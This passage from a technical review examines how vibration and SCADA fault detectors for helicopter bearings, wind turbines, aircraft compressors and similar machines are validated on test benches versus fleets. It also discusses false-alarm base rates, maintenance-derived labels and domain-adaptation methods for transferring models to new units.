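| None (taken from a helicopter) | 900 | Never above a limit | Green |
| Salt water (2 bearings) | 355 | Above a limit about 1,100 times in about 1,800 readings | Red |

Most of these treatments, such as loss of grease, can cause damage but usually did not, so the programme produced far fewer damaged examples than treated bearings. Only two of the ten treated bearings became Red. The machined pit did not grow, and the report on that bearing's teardown mentions no damage to the outer ring.

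The swashplate tests show how much two units can differ. The university ran two bearings with only a thin film of grease. One lasted more than 700 hours without a rise in any indicator. The other overheated after just over 200 hours, in a runaway that took about five hours to develop.

It is less clear whether a reading on the test stand means the same as a reading in the air. One swashplate bearing that had corroded in service gave similar values on the helicopter and on the stand. But *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests* (Dempsey and Brandon, 2013) cites a study of oil cooler bearings from Black Hawk helicopters in which an indicator responded differently to damaged bearings on the aircraft and on a test stand.

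Dempsey and Brandon propose starting from service data to reduce this risk. They first checked that an indicator had differed between damaged and undamaged gears in the nose gearboxes of Apache helicopters. They then planned to overload comparable gears on a rig until the teeth pitted, to see whether the same indicator responded. They calculated that they needed at least nine gear sets to show that damaged and undamaged gears give different readings. Showing a difference is a weaker finding than a detection rate, and even if the indicator caught the damage in all nine sets, the miss rate could still be as high as 23% at 90% confidence.

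### What aviation authorities accept from a bench

A helicopter operator who wants to replace a fixed inspection or retirement interval with monitoring needs an approval called a maintenance credit. Dempsey and Brandon summarise the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in section MG 15 of Advisory Circular 29-2C, under which the evidence can come from faults that developed in service, seeded faults on an operating helicopter, or seeded faults on a test stand. Applicants typically choose test stands because waiting for faults in service takes too long, costs too much and is dangerous. They also have to justify the alarm limits and know how fast the damage grows. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance also mentions seeded faults as a way to demonstrate detection.

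Dempsey and Brandon argue that a stand result should count only if the applicant shows that the indicator performs comparably on the aircraft. If it may not, the applicant should define the indicator's limitations so that everyone understands the risk. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, lists three parts of an approval: installing the equipment, validating the credit, and providing instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy afterwards. Tests with seeded faults are relevant mainly to validation.

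The civil guidance does not specify how much evidence is enough. SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, a guide from an engineering standards body, explicitly leaves that question to the applicant and the regulator. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer note that MG 15 gives seeded faults less than a paragraph. MG 15 also excludes systems whose failure would be catastrophic, and both of their bearings are in that category.

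The Army does set a number. An indicator must detect 90% of faults, with 90% confidence, for every way in which the part can fail. If no test bearing produces an error, the sample size needed is

m = ln(1 − 0.90) / ln(0.90) = 21.9

which means 22 damaged bearings. This is the earlier formula for a detector that has not yet failed, with 90% in place of 95%. The hanger bearing can fail by spalling or by seizing, so a full validation would need 44. The Army had three Red ones.

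Its engineers therefore took a shortcut. They measured dual-band energy on the three Red bearings, which gave 40.4, 47.5 and 49.5 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity), and fitted a Weibull distribution, often used for lifetimes, to the readings. The fitted curve puts 90% of Red bearings above about 38 g. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit lowered this figure to 31.9 g, which became the proposed Red limit. Two of the three readings came from the salt-water bearings on the stand, so the limit depends heavily on one seeded fault.

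In the Army's own data, one of the 19 Green bearings read 48.8 g, higher than two of the three Red ones, and would set off an alarm at the new limit. The indicator's AUROC for the 22 bearings is 0.96. Another indicator, bearing energy, did better, with all three Red bearings reading higher than all 19 Green ones. The engineers could not derive a limit from it in the same way because they found no Weibull curve that fitted its readings. At the fleet's existing Red limit of 14 g for bearing energy, two of the three Red bearings would have shown only as Yellow.

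The Army asked for a good deal from service before it would let monitoring replace the 2,750-hour limit on the hanger bearings:

- Mechanics had to keep checking the bearing by hand every 250 hours.
- They had to download and review the readings every 25 hours, and replace the bearing at once after a Red reading.
- If the monitoring unit broke down after a Green reading, they had 50 hours to repair it before the old limit returned.
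- The fleet's data needed an audit every year, to check that the alarm limit still met the 90% standard.

The seeded faults did help the Army extend the limit to 3,250 hours, but unexpectedly, through evidence of how long the grease lasted in the endurance runs. The extension therefore applied to bearings with and without monitoring. The programme office later stopped seeking further extensions because most hanger bearings were going to the depot as a result of the 250-hour check by hand, so a longer limit would have changed little.

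According to *EASA & FAA HUMS / VHM Developments*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, in late 2012 Europe added a certification requirement for helicopter vibration monitoring that US rules lack. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, later judged that its accepted ways of meeting such requirements were not enough to certify systems intended for adjusting maintenance. It issued new guidance on the design and in-service use of such systems.

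The FAA's *AC 43-218* (2025) defines an "airworthiness determination" as a decision, based solely on a certified monitoring system, about whether an aircraft system is in a condition for safe operation. Monitoring of the Army's hanger bearings never met this definition, because the Army kept the check by hand.

### What the bench leaves out

Prinzinger and Rickmeyer report that healthy bearings gave lower vibration readings on the university's test stands than in the helicopter fleet, because the stands lack the aircraft's other sources of vibration. Readings on aircraft also typically scatter more. An alarm limit set just above the stand's healthy readings would therefore cause false alarms in flight. Artificial noise likewise made the ordinary detector in Iunusova and Archenti's experiment more prone to false alarms on balanced rotors. A stand can also add vibration of its own. One of the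 Army Research Laboratory's rigs shook at 20 g near its operating speed until engineers stiffened it.

Loads on a bench are usually lighter and steadier than in service. The swashplate stand put at most 250 pounds on the rods that control the rotor blades, while the rods' design loads run to 4,640 pounds. The Army's report does not include measurements of how the lighter loads affected the indicators. In the Korean motor experiment described earlier, the effect of load roughly halved a network's accuracy.

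If a machine's speed changes during a recording, the spectrum blurs. In the NREL gearbox, the teeth of the fastest pair of gears meet 660 times a second at full speed, and damage raises the peaks 30 Hz to either side. A 4% drift in speed spreads the 660 Hz peak over about 26 Hz, so that it nearly reaches the peaks on either side. In Sheng's report, engineers from General Electric avoid this by resampling the signal at equal steps of shaft rotation. The method needs an accurate record of the speed, which is always available on a bench but may be missing on an older machine.

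Sensors and recording equipment also fail. A portable vibration analyser that the Army had used earlier on the same helicopter model gave less reliable signals than expected and caused thousands of false alarms. Accelerometers also broke on the university's stand, but the staff noticed and had it running again within a day. A detector in a fleet has to detect a broken sensor itself, or it may classify the sensor's output as a machine fault, just as the SKF network classified random noise as an outer-ring pit.

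Maintenance changes the signal of a healthy machine. A NASA (2013) analysis of Army helicopter nose gearboxes found that condition indicators changed when parts were replaced during overhaul, more strongly for the input pinion than for the output gear. A detector that compares a gearbox with its own earlier readings would need a new baseline after such work. Seeded-fault tests seldom cover the effects of maintenance, because they start with a freshly assembled part and end when it fails or the allotted test time runs out.

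Wang, Baraldi and Zio point out in *Deep Multi-adversarial Conditional Domain Adaptation Networks for Fault Diagnostics of Industrial Equipment* that the true condition of a part in service is typically unknown. Labels accumulate slowly even with monitoring on nearly every aircraft: the Army opened suspect bearings only 22 times in about five years. To collect healthy examples faster, its engineers were considering counting a part as sound, without opening it, after enough flight hours of healthy readings. The monitor's own output would then become the label, and a damaged bearing it had missed would be recorded as a correct result.

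## Records from fleets in service

An operator with a large fleet has many machines of one design, with faults that develop in service. But the operator cannot choose which machine fails, seldom learns when the damage began, and often replaces a suspect part before it is clear whether it would have failed. Most published tests on unseen units come from wind farms, where every turbine's control system already records operating data.

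### Thirteen turbines kept out of the tuning

This control system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), stores ten-minute averages of power, wind speed, rotor speed and component temperatures. A bearing's knocks don't show up in these averages, so a detector has to look for slower signs, such as a gearbox running hotter than expected for its load. Because faults are rare, researchers mostly train a normal-behaviour model, which learns the usual relations between readings from healthy periods and flags readings that depart from them.

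*CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents SCADA records from 36 turbines in three wind farms, one in Portugal and two off the German coast. The collection has 95 cases, each with a year of training data followed by 4 to 98 days of test data. In 44 cases the test period leads up to a fault reported by the operator or recorded in a logbook. The other 51 are normal.

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) used a later version, with 45 faults, for a strict test in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*. They compared 100 detector configurations on 23 turbines and ran the best one on 13 others they had set aside. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress the readings into a few combinations, then measured how badly these reproduced each new set of readings. A counter goes up by one for each flagged reading and down by one for each unflagged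 reading. The detector raises an alarm when the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours.

| Turbines | Faults detected | Normal periods with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 23 used to choose the method | 13 of 27 (48%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| 13 kept out | 5 of 18 (28%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |

The fall from 48% to 28% could be due to chance. If the 18 cases were independent, the true detection rate on new turbines could lie anywhere from 10% to 53%. False alarms were also rarer on the new turbines, so the detector was less likely to raise an alarm there whether or not a fault was coming. In both groups, an alarm was only about a third more likely before a fault than in a normal period. The detector missed all five faults at the Portuguese farm, which has the fewest sensors and the least certain fault dates.

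Liu and colleagues fitted a separate PCA model to each of these 13 turbines, using up to 83 days of its own healthy readings, and set the alarm threshold with up to 42 more days. Only the choice of method and settings carried over from the other 23 turbines. By design, 0.5% of healthy readings should exceed the threshold, but about 13.5% did in later normal periods, so a turbine's own baseline can go out of date within months.

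For comparison, the team ran an isolation forest, a common method that flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest. With a fixed setting that treats 9% of the training data as abnormal, it raised an alarm in 17 of the 19 normal periods. Once tuned on the 23 turbines, it scored 0.542 on a combined measure of detection, earliness and false alarms. PCA scored 0.506, and the difference is too small to show which is better. The threshold therefore mattered more than the type of detector.

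### What a few weeks of healthy data are worth

A new turbine does not have four months of history. In *Fault Diagnosis in New Wind Turbines Using Knowledge from Existing Turbines*, Jonas and Meyer (2025) measured how much detection worsens with less training data. They had data from seven turbines from one manufacturer, each a different model in a different farm. For six of them, they trained an autoencoder on the last one to eight weeks before the test period and compared its alarms with those of one trained on the turbine's full history. The table gives the F1 score for agreement between the two sets of alarms, in per cent.

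| Healthy data from the turbine | Average of six turbines | Worst turbine | Best turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 34 | 7 | 66 |
| 2 weeks | 51 | 30 | 77 |
| 1 month | 64 | 25 | 88 |
| 6 weeks | 69 | 42 | 94 |
| 2 months | 84 | 68 | 95 |

One turbine's score rose from 43 to 90 when the baseline grew from two weeks to three, while another's fell from 31 to 25 when it grew from three weeks to a month. The weather and operating states during the baseline period probably matter as much as its length. Adapting a model from another turbine raised the average score by 9 to 17 points with a two-week baseline, but lowered it by 5 to 10 points with a two-month baseline.

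These scores measure agreement between two models, and nobody confirmed that either was right. The turbines' logs mark periods with incidents but do not identify the incidents. In the example that Jonas and Meyer examine closely, the model with the full history did not respond to all of them.

Within one farm, a much shorter baseline seems to be enough. Roelofs, Gück and Faulstich (2024), in *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines*, studied ten turbines in one North Sea farm and six in another. They trained an autoencoder on a full year of data from one turbine and moved it to another in the same farm, using one to three months of the new turbine's data. Resetting only the alarm threshold gave scores close to those of a model trained on a full year of the new turbine's data. Retraining part of the network usually improved the scores slightly, and one month of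 data did about as well as three.

The year of data from the neighbouring turbine explains much of the difference from Jonas and Meyer's results. It covers summer and winter in the same wind, which a single month from the new turbine cannot. The scoring was also easier, because Roelofs and colleagues counted every reading outside normal operation as an anomaly, including those from service visits, downtime and periods of reduced power, and a stopped turbine is easy to recognise.

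The test covered only three real faults: a problem in the rotor brake and hydraulics, a failing cooling system and a broken gearbox. The transferred models detected all three. They detected the cooling problem later than the model with a full year of data, but still weeks before the repair. Three detections out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

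Fleet studies of vibration have even fewer confirmed faults. Koltsidopoulos Papatzimos (2018) compared one turbine whose gearbox bearing had spalled with the rest of the 27 turbines at the Teesside offshore farm. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) separates good recordings from those spoiled by the sensor, a task that comes before diagnosis. It has far more data, with 57,643 records from 14 turbines in 12 farms and a separate test on three unseen turbines. The recordings came from several sensor brands, at two sampling rates and in two units of acceleration.

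Some data that researchers call operational come from a test bench. *Multiscale Ordinal Complexity Analysis for Wind Turbine Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, by Almeida, Lima and colleagues, reports 97.7% accuracy on 44 bearing specimens from an "operational wind turbine" dataset, with no specimen in both the training and test data. The recordings were made on a wind-turbine test bench, and an experimenter etched the faults by hand. Each specimen also appears to be a file rather than a separate bearing. The bench stored its data in five-minute files, and there are 18 specimens for the 90 minutes of healthy recordings, 12 for the 60 minutes with roller faults, and 4 for the 20 minutes with outer-ring faults. If the specimens are files, recordings of the same bearing were in both the training and test data.

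### Why most alarms can be false

A formula extends the earlier example of a plant where few bearings are damaged. If p is the share of machines that are faulty, c the share of faults caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

If a detector catches 90% of faults and gives false alarms on 6.5% of healthy machines, then in a fleet of 1,000 machines with 1% faulty, only 9 of its 73 alarms (12%) are real. The table shows results for the same detector at different proportions of faulty machines.

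| Share of machines that are faulty | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 81% (26 of 32 bearings, as at Paderborn) | 98% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |

Bench data that are balanced or mostly faulty don't show how often alarms would be false in a fleet where few machines are faulty. They also contain too few healthy units to measure the false-alarm rate that a fleet needs. If 1% of machines are faulty, that rate has to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 330 healthy machines without a single false alarm, and the Paderborn dataset has six healthy bearings.

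Gück and colleagues deliberately balanced their wind-turbine cases between normal periods and periods that led to a fault, to test whether a detector recognises normal behaviour. With this balance, 5 of the 9 alarms on unseen turbines in the test by Liu and colleagues came before a fault. If only one period in a hundred led to a fault, about 1.3% of alarms would come before one at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

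An alarm that is right 12% of the time can still be useful. A crew that checks the 73 flagged machines finds nine of the ten faults, while checking 73 machines at random would on average find fewer than one. Whether the checks are worth doing depends on what each one requires, which may be a few minutes with the data or a crane at sea. Some work on trucks scores detectors by cost for this reason. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, report lower costs than earlier methods on a public Scania dataset, using the assumption that wear never decreases.

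A detector in service also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If 6.5% of healthy machines set one off each month, independently of the month before, 55% would have at least one within a year. In practice, the same machines would probably set off false alarms repeatedly, because of a badly placed sensor or an unusual but harmless resonance. Fewer machines would then be affected, but their crews might stop responding to alarms.

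### Compressors, etching chambers and trains

Outside wind power, *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (Zhang, Prakash and Tang, 2026) comes closest to a proper test on unseen units. The team collected 18 complete service records, from installation to removal, for one design of aircraft air compressor. Their model predicts remaining life instead of detecting a fault. It uses surge margin, the distance between the compressor's operating point and the point at which its airflow becomes unstable. Wear reduces this margin over thousands of hours, but the margin also changes by about as much between climb and descent, so the team kept only readings at high speed.

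The team left out each compressor in turn and trained on the other 17. A model with a fixed time scale was wrong by 1,276 flight hours on average. When the team estimated the time scale for each compressor from the early trend in its own surge margin, the average error fell to 426 hours with the same type of model and 412 with another. With the better model, the error fell for 16 of the 18 compressors. The two exceptions, and a third compressor whose error remained large, had no clear early trend.

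An airline should expect larger errors. The model predicts the fraction of a compressor's life that remains, and the team converted that fraction to hours using the compressor's true lifespan, which nobody knows while the compressor is still flying. In one test, the team's early estimate of the lifespan was 21% too long, an error of about 2,000 hours for a compressor that lasted 9,665 hours.

The study also tested whether a compressor's position on the aircraft matters. A fixed-scale model trained on two compressors from one aircraft had an error of 128 hours on a compressor in a similar position on another aircraft, and 1,530 hours on one in a different position on the same aircraft. Position probably matters, since Zhang and colleagues explain that air demand and duct shape differ between positions. But the compressor with the small error also lasted about as long as the two in training,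 while the other lasted some 40% longer. With one compressor in each test, the effect of position cannot be separated from the effect of lifespan.

Semiconductor plants have many copies of one tool, and a tool may contain several chambers meant to process wafers identically. Engineers put much work into making them behave alike, because a model fitted to one chamber often fails on the next. The usual methods compare tools' settings or measure each tool against a "golden" reference. Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, note that such a reference is hard to obtain on a commercial line. They assume instead that a mismatched tool has more variable data, or data that fall into more separate clusters.

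Their best score for single signals had a correlation above 0.95 with the variance and 0.5 with the number of clusters. This checks the score against their own assumption but does not show how many faults a detector would miss on a mismatched tool. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) cites a related study that adapted a model to new etching chambers without labels from them. The model's task was to detect when an etching step is complete, which happens in normal production and is much easier to learn than a rare fault.

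Other industries have suitable fleets but few public results on unseen machines. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) covers one company's 72 production machines, all from one product family, in nine plants across Europe, the Middle East and the United States. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with whole machines or whole plants held out. The system stores one vibration value per second for each channel, far too few to follow a bearing's fault frequency.

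The metro in Porto has released data from the compressors that supply its trains with air. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (2022) describes three failures, two of them air leaks and one an oil leak. It also reports that the operator requires two hours' warning to take a train off the line safely. *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025) uses a version of the data with two failures. Two failures are too few to establish a detection rate, as are the two test units in the rock-drill challenge.

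### Who reports field performance

Many of the published figures for deployed or nearly deployed systems come from the companies that sell them. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work at the rail manufacturer Alstom, reports almost perfect scores for the motors that switch railway tracks. Another vendor study with several of the same authors, *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025), reports 99.31% accuracy on ten failure cases in track circuits, which detect where trains are. Ten cases alone cannot produce that figure, so it must be calculated from signals or from several events per case, and the number of independent failures could be small.

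Vendors also publish accounts of single successes. GE Vernova's *How Early Bearing Fault Detection on a Wind Turbine Prevented a $14M* (2026) describes a main bearing that the company's software flagged before the bearing failed. The story may well be accurate, but a buyer would also need to know how many bearings failed without a warning and how many alarms led to inspections that found nothing.

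Operators publish fewer results, and those results are less favorable. The US Army's teardowns, described earlier, found damage in 1 of 8 flagged hanger bearings and 10 of 14 suspect swashplate bearings. *Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (2024), from Belgium's national train operator, covers a much larger sample of about 900 incidents in a single fleet over up to 18 months. The model reached an F1 score of about 80% on incidents outside the training data. Its task was to identify the cause of an incident that had already happened, so the score doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms on healthy trains.

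### Labels that come from maintenance

Researchers using a test bench know which bearing has a pit, but fault labels in fleet records usually depend on someone's decision, which may be late, wrong or influenced by the monitoring itself.

The Portuguese wind farm's logbook records only the time of each fault. Gück and colleagues had to estimate from the sensor data when the trouble began, and as a precaution they did not count the 14 days before each fault as normal operation. For the two German farms they had service reports and the operator's comments, and they think any error in the labelled start makes it too late. An early warning can then count as a false alarm.

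The Belgian technicians' diagnoses can also be wrong. When the model's diagnosis differs from a technician's, an expert investigates which is correct. This corrects some labels, but if the model has learned a common mistake from the technicians, the diagnoses match and nobody investigates.

In some studies, both the label and the prediction come from sensor readings. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) evaluates a model on 11 vehicle services. It classifies a service as "wear-driven" if an index calculated from the sensors had passed a critical limit beforehand, so the category does not depend on what the mechanic found. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025), the engineers' fixed limits produced no critical alerts in the real data, and the study added artificial ones. It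 also set a second limit at the 95th percentile of the readings, which flags about one reading in 20 even if the pump is healthy.

Repairs make it hard to judge a detector from service records. If a crew replaces every bearing that a detector flags, none of those bearings fails in service, and the record looks the same whether all of them were faulty or none were. Only opening the removed parts would show which. All 18 compressor records end in planned removals, so the model learned to predict when maintenance staff removed compressors, which may be well before they would have failed. If the airline changed its removal policy, the same wear would correspond to a different "remaining life".

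Knowing when a record ends can also distort a test. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-analyzed data from bearings that had run to failure on a bench. An earlier analysis had used the first 20% of each bearing's life as its healthy baseline, which requires knowing when the bearing failed, and reported a median warning time of 190 minutes. But 15 of the 17 warnings came within a minute of the end of the baseline. With a fixed-length baseline, the median warning time was 1.5 minutes for the six bearings on which the method succeeded. A classical method succeeded on all nine, with a median of 74 minutes. The same mistake is easy to make with fleet records that end in a known removal date.

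Most of these data are private. Gück and colleagues list five recent wind studies that outsiders cannot check, and one public dataset from a French wind farm has since disappeared. They had to leave the names, locations and turbine types of the German farms out of their own collection, and they shifted the dates by a random number of years. Users therefore cannot verify that two turbines are of the same design, or train a detector on data from all turbines up to one date and test it on later data.

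### Where fleets and controlled trials agree

Fleet records support the finding from the seven fans that units differ widely even when each has its own detector. After a month of data, one wind turbine's score was 25 and another's was 88. The records also support taking a baseline from the unit itself, since resetting the threshold on wind turbines with a month of local data recovered most of the performance.

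Bench and fleet evidence seem to conflict on whether training on more units helps. In the bench experiments by Vieira and colleagues, training on more bearings improved results on new ones. Roelofs and colleagues got somewhat worse results when they trained on nine turbines instead of one, and suspect overfitting to nearly identical data. Turbines in one farm are exposed to the same weather, so an extra turbine adds little new information, while each extra bearing adds another example of damage. Extra units might help more in a fleet with more varied conditions. The 2020 review *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning* gives the example of gas turbines with different configurations in different parts of the world, and warns that an operator may need a large fleet to find units similar enough to learn from.

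Transfer also looks much easier in the North Sea than on the Paderborn bench, where a network's AUROC on new bearings was 0.54, but the tasks differ. The changes in a casting's transfer function that make a vibration model fail have little effect on ten-minute averages of temperature or power. An autoencoder also has to carry over only a model of normal operation, while the Paderborn network had to recognise damage.

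Few fleet studies test whether a model can recognise a fault on one machine after learning it from another. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024) attempts this by converting each turbine's data into anomaly scores for its components, so that a classifier can use the same inputs on every turbine. Its transfer test has two turbines, only one from a farm absent from training.

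## Methods meant to carry a model to a new unit, and how they were tested

An engineer who installs a second machine can record it in good condition on the first day but may wait years for its first fault. Researchers have proposed several ways to adjust a detector to such a machine. These methods differ mainly in the data they need from it.

| Method | What it needs from the new machine |
|---|---|
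| Comparison with the unit's own baseline | Healthy recordings |
| Features tied to fault frequencies | Shaft speed and bearing dimensions |
| Matching distributions, or an adversarial network | Unlabelled recordings, normally including faults |
| Domain generalisation | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | A few labelled recordings of each fault |
| Large model pre-trained on many benches | Nothing, or a few labelled recordings of each fault |

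A test of any of these methods is informative only if it withholds whatever the engineer would not have.

### A unit's own healthy recordings

Dividing a machine's spectrum by its own healthy spectrum removes the transfer function, H. Leaving noise aside, the healthy recording is H × F₀ and a later one is H × F₁, so their ratio is F₁/F₀ whatever H is. In the earlier resonance example, one machine amplified a force at 3,000 Hz about 50 times and its twin 13 times. A pit that doubles the force would raise the reading from 50 to 100 on the first machine and from 13 to 26 on the second. A fixed alarm limit of 75 would miss the second fault, while a limit of 1.5 times the baseline would catch both. The detectors on the North Sea wind turbines, which recovered most of their performance after a month of local data, were adapted on the same principle.

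Latil, Houé Ngouna and colleagues, in *Enhancing Data-driven Vibration-based Machinery Fault Diagnosis Generalization Under Varied Conditions*, remove the healthy part of the signal in a different way. They describe each signal as a sum of as few sine waves and isolated spikes as possible, delete the components that also occur in healthy recordings from the same speed range, and pass the rest to a small network. The method needs only healthy recordings from the target, which a plant would have.

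The team trained the network at a steady 1,500 revolutions per minute and tested it on six other runs, most of them speed ramps. Accuracy did not improve on the two ramps between standstill and that speed, where slow rotation produces little vibration, but it rose on the others. All the runs came from one rig with seeded faults, so the experiment did not test whether the subtraction cancels differences between machines.

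After a crew replaces a part, the machine needs a new baseline, as the overhauled helicopter gearboxes did. If the first recordings already contain a fault, the fault becomes part of the baseline. A departure from the baseline also doesn't show what is wrong.

### Fault frequencies in hertz and per turn

The Southampton model described earlier needed only the shaft speed and bearing dimensions to move between benches, because it looked for peaks at calculated frequencies. Giving a network an envelope spectrum is not equivalent. The peaks in that spectrum lie at frequencies in hertz, which change with the machine. Berenji, Nowaczyk and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Input Presentation in Transfer Learning for Bearing Fault Detection*, list the frequencies for three public benches:

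| Bench | Shaft turns per second | Outer ring, Hz | Inner ring, Hz | Outer ring, per turn | Inner ring, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 28.8–30.0 | 103–107 | 156–162 | 3.58 | 5.42 |
| MFPT | 25.0 | 81 | 119 | 3.24 | 4.76 |
| KAIST | 50.2 | 179 | 272 | 3.58 | 5.42 |

Suppose a network trained on the Cleveland data has learned that a peak near 160 Hz means inner-ring damage and one near 105 Hz means outer-ring damage. It would classify an outer-ring fault at KAIST as inner-ring damage, because that fault produces a peak at 179 Hz. A network trained on MFPT data would make the same mistake on the Cleveland data, where the outer-ring peak at about 105 Hz is closer to MFPT's inner-ring frequency than to its outer-ring one. Dividing the peak frequencies by the shaft speed corrects both errors, because every fault is then closest to the right class.

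This may be why Berenji and colleagues got inconsistent results with the envelope. They compared 12 ways of preparing the signal and feeding it to a network, and tested each trained network on the other two benches without further training. For one type of network, the envelope raised accuracy on the Cleveland data but lowered it when the network was trained on Cleveland and tested on MFPT, or trained on MFPT and tested on KAIST. For some pairs of benches, the choice of input changed accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

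*A transfer learning-based rolling bearing fault diagnosis across machines* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a map with ringing frequency on one axis and repetition rate relative to shaft speed on the other. The knocks stay in the same place on the map when the speed changes, although the ringing frequency can still differ between machines.

### Matching distributions

Domain adaptation in the usual sense starts with labelled recordings from the bench and unlabelled ones from the new machine. *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) reports that researchers have applied it to new operating conditions, other units in a fleet, and the shifts from laboratory to field and from simulated to real data.

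The most common measure of the difference between two sets of recordings is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be features that the network computes from bench recordings, y and y′ the same features from the new machine, and k a function that gives 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

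The first two terms measure how similar the recordings are within each machine, and the last measures how similar they are between machines. If the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. Training minimises the network's classification error on the bench plus a chosen weight times MMD².

Suppose a network reduces each recording to one number, 0 for a healthy bearing on the bench and 3 for a damaged one. On the second machine, the same two conditions give 1 and 4. With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), MMD² is about 0.34. If training shifts the second machine's numbers down by 1, MMD² falls to zero, and the classifier trained on the bench works on both machines.

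If the second machine has supplied only healthy recordings, all with the value 1, shifting them to 0 is still the right correction. But MMD² is then 0.49, because the second machine has no recordings to match the damaged bearings at 3. MMD² can reach zero only if half of the healthy recordings are moved to 3, where the classifier will label them damaged.

Any method that makes the two machines' sets of features identical also makes the classifier label the same share of recordings as faulty on both. If the classifier labels all the bench recordings correctly and half of them are faulty, it will also label half of the new machine's recordings as faulty. If only 1% of the new machine's recordings are faulty, at least 49% of the classifier's labels for that machine will be wrong.

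*Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (2019) assumes that the unlabelled data from the new machine cover most of the fault types, and it notes that most earlier adaptation papers on fault diagnosis did the same. *Missing-Class-Robust Domain Adaptation by Unilateral Alignment for Fault Diagnosis* (2020) deals with a more realistic case, in which 80% of the classes are missing from the target's training data. However, its domains are the four motor loads at Case Western Reserve, so the bearings stay the same.

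*Bearing fault diagnosis under varying working condition based on domain adaptation* (2017) states that most adaptation methods allow the recordings to differ between domains but assume that the same recording implies the same label in both. This is close to assuming a small λ in the Ben-David bound. The assumption is plausible for the knock rate but not for the ringing. When the domains are far apart, the usual methods sometimes do worse than a model with no adaptation, according to *Overcoming Negative Transfer by Online Selection* (2024).

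### Adversarial networks

A domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, replaces the fixed formula with a second network. Peng and colleagues describe its three parts. A feature extractor turns each recording into features, a label classifier predicts the fault from them, and a domain discriminator guesses which machine the recording came from. The discriminator learns to reduce its own error D. The other two parts learn to reduce

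(classification error on the bench) − weight × D

so the extractor is rewarded for features that keep the faults apart but make the machines hard to distinguish.

Matching all the recordings at once can align healthy ones with faulty ones, so the team added a separate discriminator for each fault class. The new machine's recordings have no labels, so the team used the classifier's own predictions to weight each recording in each class. If those predictions start out wrong, the extra discriminators can reinforce the error.

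Peng and colleagues tested both versions on a rig at KU Leuven in Belgium with a healthy bearing and two bearings with inner-ring damage, one small and one mild. They trained at 3 shaft turns per second and tested at higher speeds. Guessing among the three classes would be right 33% of the time.

| Test speed (turns per second) | No adaptation | One discriminator | With class discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
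| 5 | 31.1% | 32.5% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 48.0% | 40.8% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 44.7% |
| 30 | 34.8% | 32.6% | 55.4% |
| 40 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |

The standard version did not help at any speed. The extended version worked very well up to about three times the training speed, but beyond that it lost most or all of its advantage. All of these scores come from the same three bearings, and the method had unlabelled recordings of all three at the test speed.

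The team also moved models between this rig and a public one that has one healthy bearing, one with an inner-ring fault and one with an outer-ring fault. This tests transfer to a different machine, but the rigs have only healthy bearings and inner-ring damage in common, and DANN assumes that both rigs have the same classes. With three bearings per rig, the test also cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the individual bearings.

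All adaptation methods have settings, such as the weight on D, that affect the result. Without labelled faults from the new machine, an engineer cannot tell which setting works best on it. Peng and colleagues write that the balance between their two kinds of discriminator can be adjusted to the application, but a plant would have to adjust it without labelled faults to check the result. Berenji and colleagues used labelled validation data to tune their models separately for every bench, including the target. This is reasonable for comparing inputs, but it gives higher scores than a plant should expect.

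### Training without data from the new machine

Domain generalisation uses labelled data from several domains and none from the target, in the hope that features common to all the training domains will also hold in the target. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis*, train on vibration, current and sound from induction motors. They blend pairs of recordings of the same fault from different domains to create new training examples, and they split the features into a part shared by all domains and a part specific to each. Every domain in their study is a working condition, and all have the same faults.

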